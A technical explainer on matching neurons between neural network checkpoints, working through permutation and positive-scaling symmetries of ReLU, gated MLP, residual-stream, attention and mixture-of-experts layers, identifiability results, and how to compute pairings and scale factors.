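# Matching neurons across model checkpoints using permutation and positive scaling

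## Neurons, checkpoints and the maps that can align them

A neural network computes its output using many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets. Developers save copies of the weights as training goes on, and each copy is a checkpoint. A developer who trains a language model on general text and then trains it a little more on medical questions (fine-tuning) has at least two checkpoints, which will usually behave differently. Neuron matching is one way to find out what changed inside the model. It pairs each neuron in one checkpoint with a neuron in the other and compares the two, allowing for a difference in how strongly they respond.

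Someone comparing two checkpoints wants to know which features of the first survived in the second, which changed, and which are new. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the general task "model diffing". They include both features that only one model has and shared features that the two models use differently. They consider the task useful in practice because many worrying behaviours, such as flattering the user, arise during fine-tuning.

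Much current work on model diffing trains a dictionary of features on the activations of both models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), for example, divides the dictionary in advance into features exclusive to model A, features exclusive to model B, and shared features. Matching neurons is cruder, but it has the clear advantage of not requiring a trained dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that an apparent difference between two models can come partly from the dictionary's training. However, matching neurons relies on the strong assumption that the two checkpoints keep their shared features in corresponding neurons.

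### Terms

A hidden layer multiplies its input by weights, adds a constant (the bias) to each result, and passes each sum through a nonlinearity. A common nonlinearity is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden layer's output. Current language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks that each contain a small feed-forward network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). In a transformer, "neuron" means one hidden unit of an MLP.

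A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as a text being in French. It may be encoded in one neuron or spread over many. Barez and colleagues say that a feature's activation should both predict the presence of the concept and have a causal effect on what the model does with it. They call a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to two or more distinct concepts and influences behaviour tied to each. Because neurons and features are different things, matching neurons matches features only indirectly.

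To compare two checkpoints, one runs the same N inputs through both and records the activations of the h neurons in a chosen layer. This gives two activation matrices, R and R′, each with one row per input and one column per neuron. An alignment map is a function that carries R to R′; here it is an h × h matrix M, chosen so that RM is close to R′. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, count two representations as equivalent, relative to a class of maps, if some map in the class carries one exactly onto the other. Whether two layers are "the same" under this definition therefore depends on which maps are allowed.

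Two checkpoints are related if one descends from the other by further training, or if both descend from a common trained ancestor. They are independent runs if each began from its own random initialisation. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) bases this distinction only on the initial weights. Two models with different random seeds count as independent even if they learned from the same data, or if one learned to imitate the other's outputs.

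The distinction determines whether a neuron's position helps to match it. Standard initialisation and the usual training algorithms treat all neurons in a layer alike, so the seventeenth neuron of one run has no particular relation to the seventeenth neuron of another. A fine-tuned model, however, starts with all its parent's neurons in their original positions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites earlier findings that such models stay close to their parents in weight space and mostly adjust existing capabilities. The natural first guess for a fine-tuned model is therefore index identity, which pairs neuron i with neuron i. This can still fail because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, someone who wants to hide a model's origin can fine-tune it and then shuffle its hidden units.

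### A network with two neurons

Shuffling hides the origin and costs nothing in performance, and a very small network is enough to see why. Let it have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two ReLU neurons and one output:

- neuron 1 = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1)
- neuron 2 = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂)
- output = 8 × neuron 1 + 3 × neuron 2

For the input (1, 2) the neurons take the values 4 and 1, and the output is 35. For the input (1, −1) they take the values 0 and 4, and the output is 12.

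If we swap the neurons, so that the old neuron 2 comes first and each neuron keeps its own output weight, the output stays the same. The swap only changes the order of the terms in the sum.

Next, we multiply the input weights and bias of the old neuron 1 by 4, which gives ReLU(4x₁ + 8x₂ − 4), and divide its output weight by 4, from 8 to 2. For (1, 2), this neuron has the value 16 and contributes 2 × 16 = 32, as before. For (1, −1), it is still 0. The network's outputs for these two inputs are again 35 and 12, and its output is unchanged for every other input too, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) whenever c is positive. A negative factor would not work because it would make the neuron active for inputs where it was previously inactive.

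*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that a neuron's input weights w, bias b and output weights a can be replaced with αw, αb and a/α, for any positive α, without changing the function. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts h! possible orderings and h independent scale factors for a layer of h neurons, so ten neurons have 3,628,800 orderings. Reordering neurons preserves the function with any activation function, but rescaling them does not with some, such as the sigmoid and tanh.

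With both changes made, the activations in the example go from (4, 1) and (0, 4) to (1, 16) and (4, 0). A single map of the form PD accounts for the whole difference, where P is a permutation matrix (a single 1 in each row and column, zeros elsewhere) and D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. Here P swaps the two columns, D has the diagonal entries 1 and 4, and RPD equals R′ exactly. Someone who compared the two versions by position would miss this and conclude that both neurons had changed completely.

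Every ReLU network has these two symmetries, reordering and rescaling, which change the weights without changing the function. According to *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), each architecture has some networks with no other symmetries, but also a non-negligible set of networks that have more. So two checkpoints could compute the same function and still have no map PD between them.

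### Classes of map

A permutation-and-scaling map is one option among several. In the table, h is the width of the layer.

| Class of map | Matrix M | What each aligned neuron consists of | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index identity | I | the neuron at the same position | none |
| Permutation | P | one neuron from any position | h! orderings |
| Permutation with positive scaling | PD | a positive multiple of one neuron | h! orderings and h positive numbers |
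| Orthogonal (rotation or reflection) | Q, with QᵀQ = I | a weighted sum of neurons, with distances preserved | h(h − 1)/2 real numbers |
| Invertible linear | any invertible A | a weighted sum of neurons | h² real numbers |

Each class in the table contains the one above it, except that the scaling maps and the orthogonal maps do not contain each other. Both include all permutations and are subsets of the invertible linear maps.

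The small network shows this in both directions. In the original version, the two activation vectors, (4, 1) and (0, 4), are 5 apart. After neuron 1 is rescaled, they are about 16.3 apart. Orthogonal maps preserve distances, so none can undo this harmless change. Conversely, a clockwise rotation by 45 degrees sends (4, 1) to roughly (3.5, −2.1). Each new coordinate mixes both neurons, which no map PD can do, and the second is negative, which a ReLU neuron's output can never be. The only maps in both classes are the permutations, because each column of an orthogonal matrix has length 1, which forces every scale factor to equal 1.

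If a rotation aligns two checkpoints better than a permutation with scaling does, a looser constraint cannot be the whole explanation, because rotations can mix neurons but cannot rescale them individually. Only the invertible linear maps allow both, so on the data used for fitting, the best of them always does at least as well as the best rotation or the best permutation with scaling. Klabunde and colleagues list six groups of maps that researchers commonly use to define equivalence. The list includes a common scale factor for the whole layer but no separate factor for each neuron, though they say it is not exhaustive.

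A flexible map can create the agreement it is supposed to measure, so the most general map is not always the best choice. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) gives the extreme example of a deep network used as the map, which can build one model's structure from the activations of an unrelated model. Even a linear map can create agreement if a layer has more neurons than there are test inputs, because an invertible linear map can then turn any full-rank activation matrix into any other. Klabunde and colleagues credit this objection to Kornblith.

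*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) measured the effect on synthetic 64-dimensional data in which the true correlation between two representations was known. On held-out data, the best rotation came within 0.004 of the true correlation on average. A rotation followed by a separate scale factor for each dimension overstated it by 0.038, and a full linear map overstated it by 0.063. These results are a reason to fit the scale factors in PD on one set of inputs and test them on another. However, 0.038 is not an estimate for PD, because the paper's scale factors followed a rotation, which can mix neurons, and PD cannot.

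A permutation also requires two layers of equal width. Most fine-tuned models meet this requirement, but a descendant pruned to a smaller size may not. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) describes *soft matching*, which lets a neuron divide its weight among several partners and reduces to an ordinary permutation when the widths are equal.

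### Existence, sameness and sufficiency

Once a matching has been found, three questions are easy to confuse: whether a matching exists, whether the neurons in a matched pair represent the same feature, and whether permutation and positive scaling are sufficient to align the checkpoints.

Finding the one-to-one pairing of neurons with the highest total similarity is a standard computation called the assignment problem. It has a solution for any two layers of equal width, even if they contain only random noise, so a study must also show that the paired neurons are more similar than chance would produce. Some pairs can be poor matches even when the total similarity is high. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) suggests how this might happen. If one network uses six neurons for human faces and the other uses five, the sixth has no proper counterpart and is paired with an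 almost unrelated neuron.

It is harder to tell whether two matched neurons are the same feature. Suppose a neuron responds to wheels in both checkpoints but also responds to faces after fine-tuning. The two versions may agree perfectly on pictures of wheels, and a test set without faces will not reveal the difference. Matching activations also don't establish the causal half of the definition, because later layers may use the neuron differently.

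Conversely, two models can represent exactly the same features and still match badly. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) derives this for neurons that are linear mixtures of underlying features. The permutation score reaches 1 only if the two models mix the features in the same way, apart from the order and sign of the neurons. For example, pairing a neuron that represents one feature with a neuron that represents three in equal parts gives a score of 1/√3, or about 0.58, even though both models represent the same features.

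A restricted map is sufficient if it aligns two checkpoints about as well as a more general map does, on data not used for fitting. Sufficiency is a property of the whole layer, so a map can fail even if many individual pairs match very well. It can also be sufficient when many of the matched neurons are polysemantic. Barez and colleagues warn that a feature's direction can rotate during fine-tuning, and that dictionary methods cannot currently tell a rotated feature from a new one. Neuron matching has a similar weakness, because a feature that has moved from one neuron to a combination of several will look as if it has been lost. An unmatched neuron is therefore weak evidence of a new feature until someone has checked whether a more general map finds a match for it.

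### From Li et al. to Godfrey et al.

Researchers knew that hidden neurons can be reordered without changing a network's output long before anyone matched them in large trained networks. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, traces the observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. In 1992, Sussmann proved that in tanh networks with one hidden layer and no redundant neurons, reordering neurons and flipping their signs are the only ways to change the weights without changing the output.

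Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random seeds and asked how closely they could align one network with another by reordering its neurons. They compared neurons by correlation, which ignores the scale of a neuron's activations, so the comparison in effect already allowed for positive scaling. Many neurons had a close match in the other network, but others had none. Several groups later used the same kind of matching to find paths of low loss between the weights of two networks.

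Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out, for several activation functions, which invertible linear maps can be applied before the activation with the same effect as applying some invertible linear map after it. For ReLU, these are exactly the matrices PD, where P is a permutation matrix and D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. When they joined the early layers of one classifier to the late layers of another, a general linear map worked better than a map of this form, so the neurons of the two networks were not just reordered and rescaled copies of each other.

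Both papers tested independent runs. More recent theoretical work also concerns independent runs. For example, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) puts rival criteria for "the same representation" in a single order and analyzes when such runs will meet them. Li and colleagues left the comparison of one network with itself at different points in training to future work. For language models with a common ancestor, the results of Zhu and colleagues and of Sweeney date only from 2025 and 2026. Sweeney's results concern the coordinates of the residual stream, the vector that each transformer block reads from and adds to. These coordinates are not neurons in the sense used here.

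## Choosing the permitted map for each kind of layer

A ReLU layer permits reordering and positive rescaling because the next layer can undo both exactly. For other layers, the alignment map can likewise make any change that the following weights can undo. Gated MLPs, for example, permit negative scale factors, and the residual stream permits rotations.

### What the next layer can absorb

Suppose a hidden layer computes σ(Wx + b), where the nonlinearity σ acts on each coordinate separately, and the next layer multiplies the result by a matrix V. If we multiply W and b by an invertible matrix A, the neurons compute σ(A(Wx + b)). Suppose also that some invertible matrix B satisfies σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every vector z. Then the new activations are B times the old ones, and changing V to VB⁻¹ restores the original output. Godfrey and colleagues call the set of all such matrices A the intertwiner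 group of σ. Each hidden layer can have its own A, because the next layer cancels the change.

The map B aligns the two sets of activations and may differ from A. The two maps are equal for ReLU. For σ(z) = z², multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by either 3 or −3 multiplies its activation by 9.

The proof for ReLU has two steps. The first shows that A cannot mix neurons. Differentiating σ(Az) = Bσ(z) with respect to z_j gives, for neuron i,

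σ′((Az)_i) · a_ij = b_ij · σ′(z_j).

Choose j so that a_ij is not zero, and hold z_j at a positive value, where the slope of ReLU is 1, so that the right-hand side is constant. If row i of A had a second non-zero entry, a_ik, then changing z_k would move (Az)_i from negative to positive, and the left-hand side would jump from 0 to a_ij. So each row has exactly one non-zero entry. Since A is invertible, these entries lie in different columns, and A is a permutation matrix times a diagonal matrix.

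The second step determines the signs of the diagonal entries. As we saw in the two-neuron network, a ReLU neuron can be scaled by any positive factor but not by a negative one, so the diagonal entries are all positive, and B = A.

Mixing fails even with two neurons, because ReLU(z₁ + z₂) is not a weighted sum of ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂). If it were, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) would force both weights to be 1. But at (1, −1), ReLU(z₁ + z₂) is 0, while ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) is 1.

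Godfrey and colleagues prove the first step for any σ that is neither constant nor linear and is differentiable except at finitely many points. For such activations only the permitted scale factors remain to be found:

- Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero, has the same group as ReLU.
- The sigmoid permits permutations only. So does GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use.
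- The identity function, which is linear, permits every invertible matrix.

The definition covers only linear changes, so it misses some symmetries that also change the next layer's bias. For example, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the network computes the same function if we flip the signs of a sigmoid neuron's input weights, bias and output weights and add a suitable constant to the next layer's bias. Two perfectly anticorrelated sigmoid neurons may therefore be the same neuron up to this symmetry.

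Scaling is not a symmetry of GELU but may still be a fair approximation. Godfrey and colleagues compared GELU(λz) with λ·GELU(z) for normally distributed inputs. For large λ, the root-mean-square error is about 0.127λ, or roughly a fifth of the typical size of λ·GELU(z). Their formula gives a larger relative error, about 64%, as λ approaches zero, because GELU is almost a straight line near zero. A scale factor well below 1 in a GELU layer is therefore harder to explain as a rescaling that barely changes the layer's function.

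### The retraining test

To test the theory, Godfrey and colleagues trained a five-layer convolutional network (CNN) to about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. A convolutional layer applies each filter at every position, and the filter's outputs form a channel, so the researchers applied their maps to channels.

They multiplied one layer's weights and biases by a random matrix, froze the network up to and including that layer, and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. The matrix was either a random permutation with random positive scale factors or a random orthogonal matrix. Over ten trials with different seeds, the network lost significantly less accuracy with the scaled permutation than with the orthogonal matrix.

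The algebra predicts this result. After a permutation with positive scaling, changing the next layer's weights from V to VB⁻¹ is enough to preserve the network's output. After a rotation, ReLU sets different combinations of the inputs to zero, and no single matrix in the next layer can correct for this on every input, though later layers can still learn to compensate in part. The test compares a network with an altered copy of itself, so it confirms the symmetry but gives no evidence that two separately trained checkpoints, or a parent and its descendant, differ by such a map.

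The network in this test had no batch normalisation, a step in many CNNs that standardises each neuron's input over a batch of examples and then applies a learned gain and bias. With batch normalisation, the scale of the incoming weights has no effect, and the gain and bias set the scale of the activation. Anyone who matches such neurons by their weights should first rescale each neuron's incoming weights to the same length.

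A similar step works on activations. *Relative Representations* (García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues, 2024) subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. This removes any positive scale factor, so only the permutation remains to be found.

There is also some evidence that the symmetry affects what individual neurons represent. The ReLU group consists of exactly the invertible linear maps that send every positive neuron axis to a positive neuron axis, so ReLU singles out these axes. Godfrey and colleagues counted the image-classifier channels whose strongest activations overlapped with labelled concepts. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the share of such channels fell as they rotated the representation away from the neuron axes, but it did not fall when they removed the ReLU from the residual output. However, the modified network had far fewer of these channels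 even before rotation, and inside its residual blocks the share tended to rise under rotation.

### MLP blocks in transformers

An ungated transformer MLP is a hidden layer of the kind already described, so *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) allows only permutations when the activation is GELU.

For ReLU, they also allow splitting a neuron. Since ReLU(z) = ReLU(αz) + ReLU((1 − α)z) for any α between 0 and 1, two neurons can together compute the output of one. This helps when matching a widened descendant. Between layers of equal width there are no spare neurons, so their maps reduce to ordinary permutations. These maps leave out ReLU's separate scale factors, which one can add back.

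Many current language models use a gated MLP instead. It computes

V(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux),

where G is the gate matrix, U the up-projection, V the down-projection, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Write gᵢ and uᵢ for row i of G and U, and vᵢ for column i of V. Hidden neuron i has the activation

hᵢ = σ(gᵢ·x)(uᵢ·x)

and adds hᵢvᵢ to the output.

The up-projection enters this product linearly, so multiplying uᵢ by any non-zero number c, including a negative one, multiplies hᵢ by c. Dividing vᵢ by c cancels the change. For example, if σ(gᵢ·x) = 0.5 and uᵢ·x = −4, the neuron's activation is −2 and it contributes −2vᵢ. With c = −3, the activation becomes 6 and the column becomes −vᵢ/3, so the contribution is still −2vᵢ.

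The gate has less freedom, since the rows of G can be permuted but not rescaled. SiLU, a common gate activation, is z·s(z), where s is the sigmoid. If SiLU(cz) were a constant multiple of SiLU(z), the ratio s(cz)/s(z) would be constant. For positive c, both sigmoids approach 1 as z grows, so the ratio would have to be 1, which requires c = 1. For negative c, one sigmoid falls as the other rises, so the ratio cannot be constant. The same argument applies to GELU gates. Any permutation must move gᵢ, uᵢ and vᵢ together, because the product pairs each gate with its own up-projection.

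The resulting map on the hidden activations is a permutation with non-zero scale factors of either sign. A search limited to positive scaling would miss a neuron whose sign someone had reversed, even though the reversal doesn't change the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning in small steps is unlikely to reverse a whole up-projection row while leaving its gate alone, but someone who wants to disguise a model can do it in one line of code. Scoring pairs by the absolute value of their correlation lets the search match sign-reversed neurons too. With a ReLU gate, the gate row can also be scaled by a positive factor. The weights then have two free scales per neuron, but only the product of the two can be determined from the activations.

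This algebra proves that the listed changes are exact. It does not prove that a gated MLP with special weights has no others.

### The residual stream

Most transformer blocks normalise the residual stream before reading from it. RMSNorm, a common choice, divides the vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. A rotation does not change the vector's length, so rotating before the division gives the same result as rotating after it.

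Rotating a vector before applying the gains, rather than after, can change the result. With gains of 1 and 2, the vector (1, 0) is unchanged by the gains, and a quarter turn then takes it to (0, 1). If the quarter turn comes first, the second gain doubles the result to (0, 2). To avoid this, one can fold the gains into the weight matrices that read the normalised vector and set the gains to 1. The whole stream can then be rotated if every matrix that writes to it applies the rotation and every matrix that reads from it applies the inverse. Theus and colleagues credit Ashkboos and colleagues (2024) with this observation. They extend it to LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring linear layers.

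Permutations with sign changes, the maps in the title of Sweeney's paper, don't require folding as long as each gain moves with its coordinate.

Godfrey and colleagues show that all the points joined by residual connections must share one map. In their argument, a block adds r to the residual stream s. If earlier layers have applied a map A₁ to s and the block applies A₂ to r, the next layer receives A₁s + A₂r. In general, this equals a single map applied to s + r only if A₁ = A₂. A transformer therefore has one rotation for its whole stream, while each MLP has its own permutation for its hidden neurons. In a ResNet that applies ReLU after each addition, the shared map must be a permutation with positive scaling.

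The stream's rotation matters for neuron matching only if one compares weights. When the stream rotates, an MLP's hidden activations stay the same because the rotation of the input weights cancels the rotation of the input, but the weight rows can look completely different. Theus and colleagues therefore include the stream's rotation in their formula for matching MLP neurons from their weights.

### Attention heads and experts

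An attention head uses the dot product of a query vector and a key vector to set how much one token draws on another. This score depends only on the product of the query and key weight matrices, so one can multiply the query weights by any invertible matrix and cancel it in the key weights. The fifth coordinate of a query vector therefore need not mean the same thing in two models. The value and output matrices can be changed in the same way, using a separate invertible matrix. Theus and colleagues therefore compare the query-key and value-output products instead of the individual matrices.

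Rotary position embeddings, which many current language models use, reduce this freedom. They rotate each pair of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position, and the map on the queries and keys must commute with these rotations. If each pair rotates at its own rate, the map can only rotate and scale each pair separately. Rotary embeddings don't affect the freedom in the value and output matrices.

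A permutation can reorder whole attention heads because the model sums their outputs. But if several query heads share the same keys and values, the permutation must keep each group together.

A mixture-of-experts model has a similar symmetry on a larger scale. It contains several MLPs, called experts, and a gating network that scores them for each input. A softmax turns the scores into weights for combining the experts' outputs. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2025) identifies two changes that leave the model's function unchanged: reordering the experts along with their gating weights, and adding the same vector to every expert's gating weights and the same number to every gating bias. The second has no effect because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Subtracting the mean of the gating weights across experts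 removes the shared vector, and should be done before comparing them.

Tran and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose that the gating uses all the experts, that the experts compute different functions, and that no two pairs of gating vectors have the same difference. Then two models that compute the same function must have the same number of experts and be related by a reordering and a common shift. When only the top few experts run, the theorem needs stronger conditions. One is that any two experts differ somewhere in every region of input space, however small, which distinct ReLU networks do not generally meet. Even then, the theorem establishes agreement between matched experts only on the inputs that select them. An expert can behave arbitrarily on inputs it never receives, so it makes sense to compare experts on the tokens that the gating network sends them.

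The theorems treat each expert as a sealed unit. Once the experts are paired, their hidden neurons still need matching in the usual way.

### How weight decay narrows the choice

Training can affect two sets of weights differently even when they compute the same function. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, in effect penalises the sum of their squares. Godfrey and colleagues note that it reduces the scaling symmetry. In the two-neuron network from the previous section, the first neuron has input weights 1 and 2, a bias of −1 and an output weight of 8, so its squares add up to 70. Multiplying the input weights and bias by 4 and dividing the output weight by 4 leaves the function unchanged but raises the total to 100. The total is smallest, at about 39, when the factor is about 1.8 and the input weights and bias together have the same length as the output weight.

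This balance would fix the scale of every neuron if training reached it, but in practice weight decay only pushes the weights towards it. A fine-tuned model also starts from its parent's scales, so a fitted factor far from 1 needs an explanation, such as deliberate rescaling or a real change in how strongly the neuron responds.

Other freedoms remain because they don't change the sum of squares. These include reordering neurons, reversing the sign of an up-projection row, and rotating the residual stream once the gains are folded in. For a query-key product, the balanced solutions still differ by rotations and reflections, but no longer by arbitrary invertible maps.

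### When equal functions imply matching neurons

The permutations and positive scalings described so far leave a network's output unchanged. Matching relies on the converse, that two networks with the same function differ only by these changes. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) formalizes the question of whether this converse holds.

 

That paper calls a set of weights identifiable if every other set that gives the same outputs is a reordered and rescaled version of it. The definition specifies the inputs on which the outputs must agree and which other sets of weights are considered. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) uses the same notion of equivalence and looks for conditions that guarantee identifiability.

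The geometry of ReLU networks makes such results possible. The network's function is made of flat pieces that meet along creases, and each crease marks where a neuron switches on or off. A first-layer neuron has a straight crease, whose position determines the neuron's input weights and bias up to a common factor. The creases of later neurons bend where they cross those of earlier layers, which helps reveal the order of the layers.

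Early theorems covered only networks whose layers never get wider (Phuong and Lampert, 2020) or whose hidden layers are at least as wide as the input (Grigsby and colleagues, 2023). Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, extended the result to every architecture whose input and hidden layers have at least two units. Each of these architectures has a non-empty open set of identifiable weights, so weights in that set remain identifiable under small enough changes. The number of independent directions in which the function can vary is therefore the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, since each hidden neuron has one free scale. The two-neuron network has nine parameters, counting an output bias, and so seven such directions.

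The word "most" in the title refers to architectures. An open set may be small, and the theorem does not show that a typical trained network lies in it.

There are several kinds of exception. A neuron that never switches on can have almost any weights. Two neurons with identical input weights can divide their output weights between them in any proportion. Other exceptions involve no waste at all. Consider these two networks, each with three neurons:

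- ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)
- ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The two networks compute the same function, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z and the three inputs to ReLU add up to zero. The function's gradient changes across three lines, so each network needs all three of its neurons. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, −1) both give the activations (1, 0, 0) in the first network, but they give (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) in the second, so no map, linear or nonlinear, can recover the second network's activations from the first's.

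That example depends on an exact coincidence, so a slight change to the weights would destroy it. Grillo and Montúfar show that deeper networks can have exceptions that survive such changes. They construct an open set of weight settings in which no neuron is removable, but each setting computes the same function as a continuous family of others that reordering and rescaling don't account for.

The bigger limitation for comparing checkpoints is that these theorems assume exactly equal functions. A fine-tuned model computes a different function from its parent, and the theorems don't establish that similar functions have similar neurons. A better reason to expect neurons in related checkpoints to match is that the checkpoints started from the same weights.

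### Which map to try

For related checkpoints, index identity is the baseline at every site. The last column lists the first map to try when index identity fits poorly or the checkpoints come from independent runs.

| Site | Exact symmetry | Map to try first |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU or leaky ReLU hidden layer | permutation with positive scaling | the same |
| Ungated GELU or SiLU MLP | permutation | permutation, then positive scaling as an approximation |
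| Sigmoid hidden layer | permutation, and sign reversal with a change to the next bias | permutation, scoring pairs by absolute correlation |
| Gated MLP with a SiLU or GELU gate | permutation with non-zero scaling of either sign | the same, scoring pairs by absolute correlation |
| Hidden layer with no nonlinearity | any invertible linear map | invertible linear map |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | one rotation or reflection for the whole stream, after folding in the gains | one orthogonal map shared by all layers |
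| Query-key and value-output pairs | invertible map within each head, narrower for query-key pairs with rotary embeddings | no coordinate matching; compare the matrix products |
| Attention heads | permutation, within any grouping of shared keys and values | permutation of heads |
| Experts | permutation, with a common shift of the gating weights and biases | permutation of experts, then neuron matching inside each pair |

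## Computing the matching and the scale factors

For most of the hidden layers in that table, the map to try is a permutation with a scale factor for each neuron. To compute it, one runs the same inputs through both checkpoints, scores every pair of neurons for similarity, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, and fits a scale factor to each pair. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) also scores pairs of neurons and then matches them, both between different networks and between training stages of one network. It scores each pair by comparing the regions of input space where each neuron is active. Most other work compares activations or weights directly.

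### Inputs and activations

The inputs should include both general text and text from the fine-tuning domain, because activations provide no information about a neuron that never responds. Setting some inputs aside for testing also helps.

Both checkpoints must process identical token sequences, so that each row of the two activation matrices refers to the same token in the same context. Running each model on text it generated itself would break this correspondence. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) correlates activations token by token across models and calls the matching neurons "Rosetta Neurons". Shuffling one model's token positions before computing the correlations reduced the number of matches to only roughly 20 to 100.

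*Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (Verma, Murray and Duh, 2025) used about 10,000 tokens to match neurons between MLPs within one transformer, in order to merge the MLPs. The computation is the same for two checkpoints. That many tokens is enough for neurons that fire often. But a neuron that fires on one token in 5,000 would fire only about twice, and its correlations would be mostly chance, so neurons that fire rarely need a far larger sample.

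Verma and colleagues recorded the values just before the nonlinearity, but here a neuron means the value after it. With ReLU, two neurons may agree whenever they are active and differ only in how negative their inputs are the rest of the time. This difference lowers the correlation before the nonlinearity but does not affect later layers.

A neuron counts as dead if it outputs zero on every input in the sample. Its variance is then zero, so its correlation with any other neuron is 0/0, and one should remove it before matching. Smooth activations such as GELU rarely output exactly zero, so they need a small variance threshold instead. A neuron that is dead in one checkpoint and active in the other is worth recording, since fine-tuning may have switched it on or off. The final permutation must still include the dead neurons, which one can match by their weights.

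### Scoring the pairs

The usual score is the Pearson correlation, which is the dot product of two mean-centered activation vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Multiplying one vector by a positive number multiplies the dot product and that vector's length by the same amount, so the correlation does not change. One can therefore look for the pairing before knowing any of the scale factors.

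In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) instead look for the permutation that minimises the total squared difference between one network's activations and the reordered activations of the other. After expanding the square, only the sum of the dot products of paired neurons depends on the permutation, so the task is again an assignment problem, with plain dot products as scores. Correlation worked equally well on their independently trained networks, but they preferred least squares because it was easier to implement.

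Dot products, however, depend on scale, so a harmless rescaling can give the wrong pairing a higher total. Suppose a parent has two neurons whose activations on three inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 0), and someone multiplies the first neuron by 4 in a copy. The copy's neurons are then (4, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 0). The correct pairing has dot products of 4 and 10, a total of 14, but the wrong pairing has 3 and 12, a total of 15. With correlations, the correct pairing has the higher total, 2.00 compared with about 1.89.

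### From scores to a one-to-one pairing

Suppose each checkpoint has three neurons, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | .90 | .85 | .10 |
| A2 | .88 | .30 | .05 |
| A3 | .20 | .15 | .70 |

A greedy method takes the largest number first, which pairs A1 with B1. The largest number left is .70, for A3 and B3. That leaves A2 paired with B2 at .30, for a total of 1.90. The best assignment pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of .85 + .88 + .70 = 2.43. Compared with the greedy result, the number for A1 is .05 lower and the number for A2 is .58 higher.

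Checking every ordering is practical for three neurons, which have only six, but not for thousands. The problem is still easy to solve exactly, and Khosla and Williams (2023) explain why in *Soft Matching Distance*. Suppose each neuron can divide one unit of weight among several partners, provided that every neuron on the other side also receives exactly one unit. The total score is linear in these shares, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of allowed tables of shares. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, the corners are exactly the permutations. Splitting a neuron therefore never improves the total, and linear programming finds the best permutation. Specialised methods such as the Hungarian and Jonker–Volgenant algorithms are faster. Verma and colleagues used the Jonker–Volgenant implementation in SciPy, a standard Python library.

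The matching with the highest total correlation can include ambiguous pairs. In the example, A1 and A2 both correlate strongly with B1, and a new sample of text could easily reverse the .02 difference. It is therefore sensible to store each pair's correlation along with the highest correlation that either neuron has with any other neuron.

### Fitting the scale factors

Let a and b be the activation vectors of a matched pair, a from the first checkpoint and b from the second. The best scale c minimises

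‖ca − b‖² = c²(a·a) − 2c(a·b) + b·b.

Setting the derivative to zero gives c = a·b / a·a. If that is negative, the error increases steadily as c rises from zero, so the best nonnegative choice is zero. Hence

c = max(0, a·b / a·a).

A result of zero means that no positive scale helps, and one should treat the pair as unmatched.

If a = (1, 0, 2, 2) and b = (2, 0, 3, 5), then a·a = 9 and a·b = 18, so the scale factor is c = 18/9 = 2. The scaled vector is (2, 0, 4, 4). Its squared error from b is 2, which is about 5% of b·b = 38.

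This formula does not subtract the means, because rescaling a ReLU neuron cannot add a constant to it. Correlation subtracts them, so two neurons can be perfectly correlated even when no scale factor maps one to the other. For example, the vectors (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) have a correlation of 1, but the best scale, about 5.3, turns the first into (5.3, 10.6, 15.9). ReLU activations are never negative, so a·b is never negative, and the max only matters for activations that can be negative, such as GELU. For gated MLPs, one should omit the max, because their exact symmetry allows negative factors.

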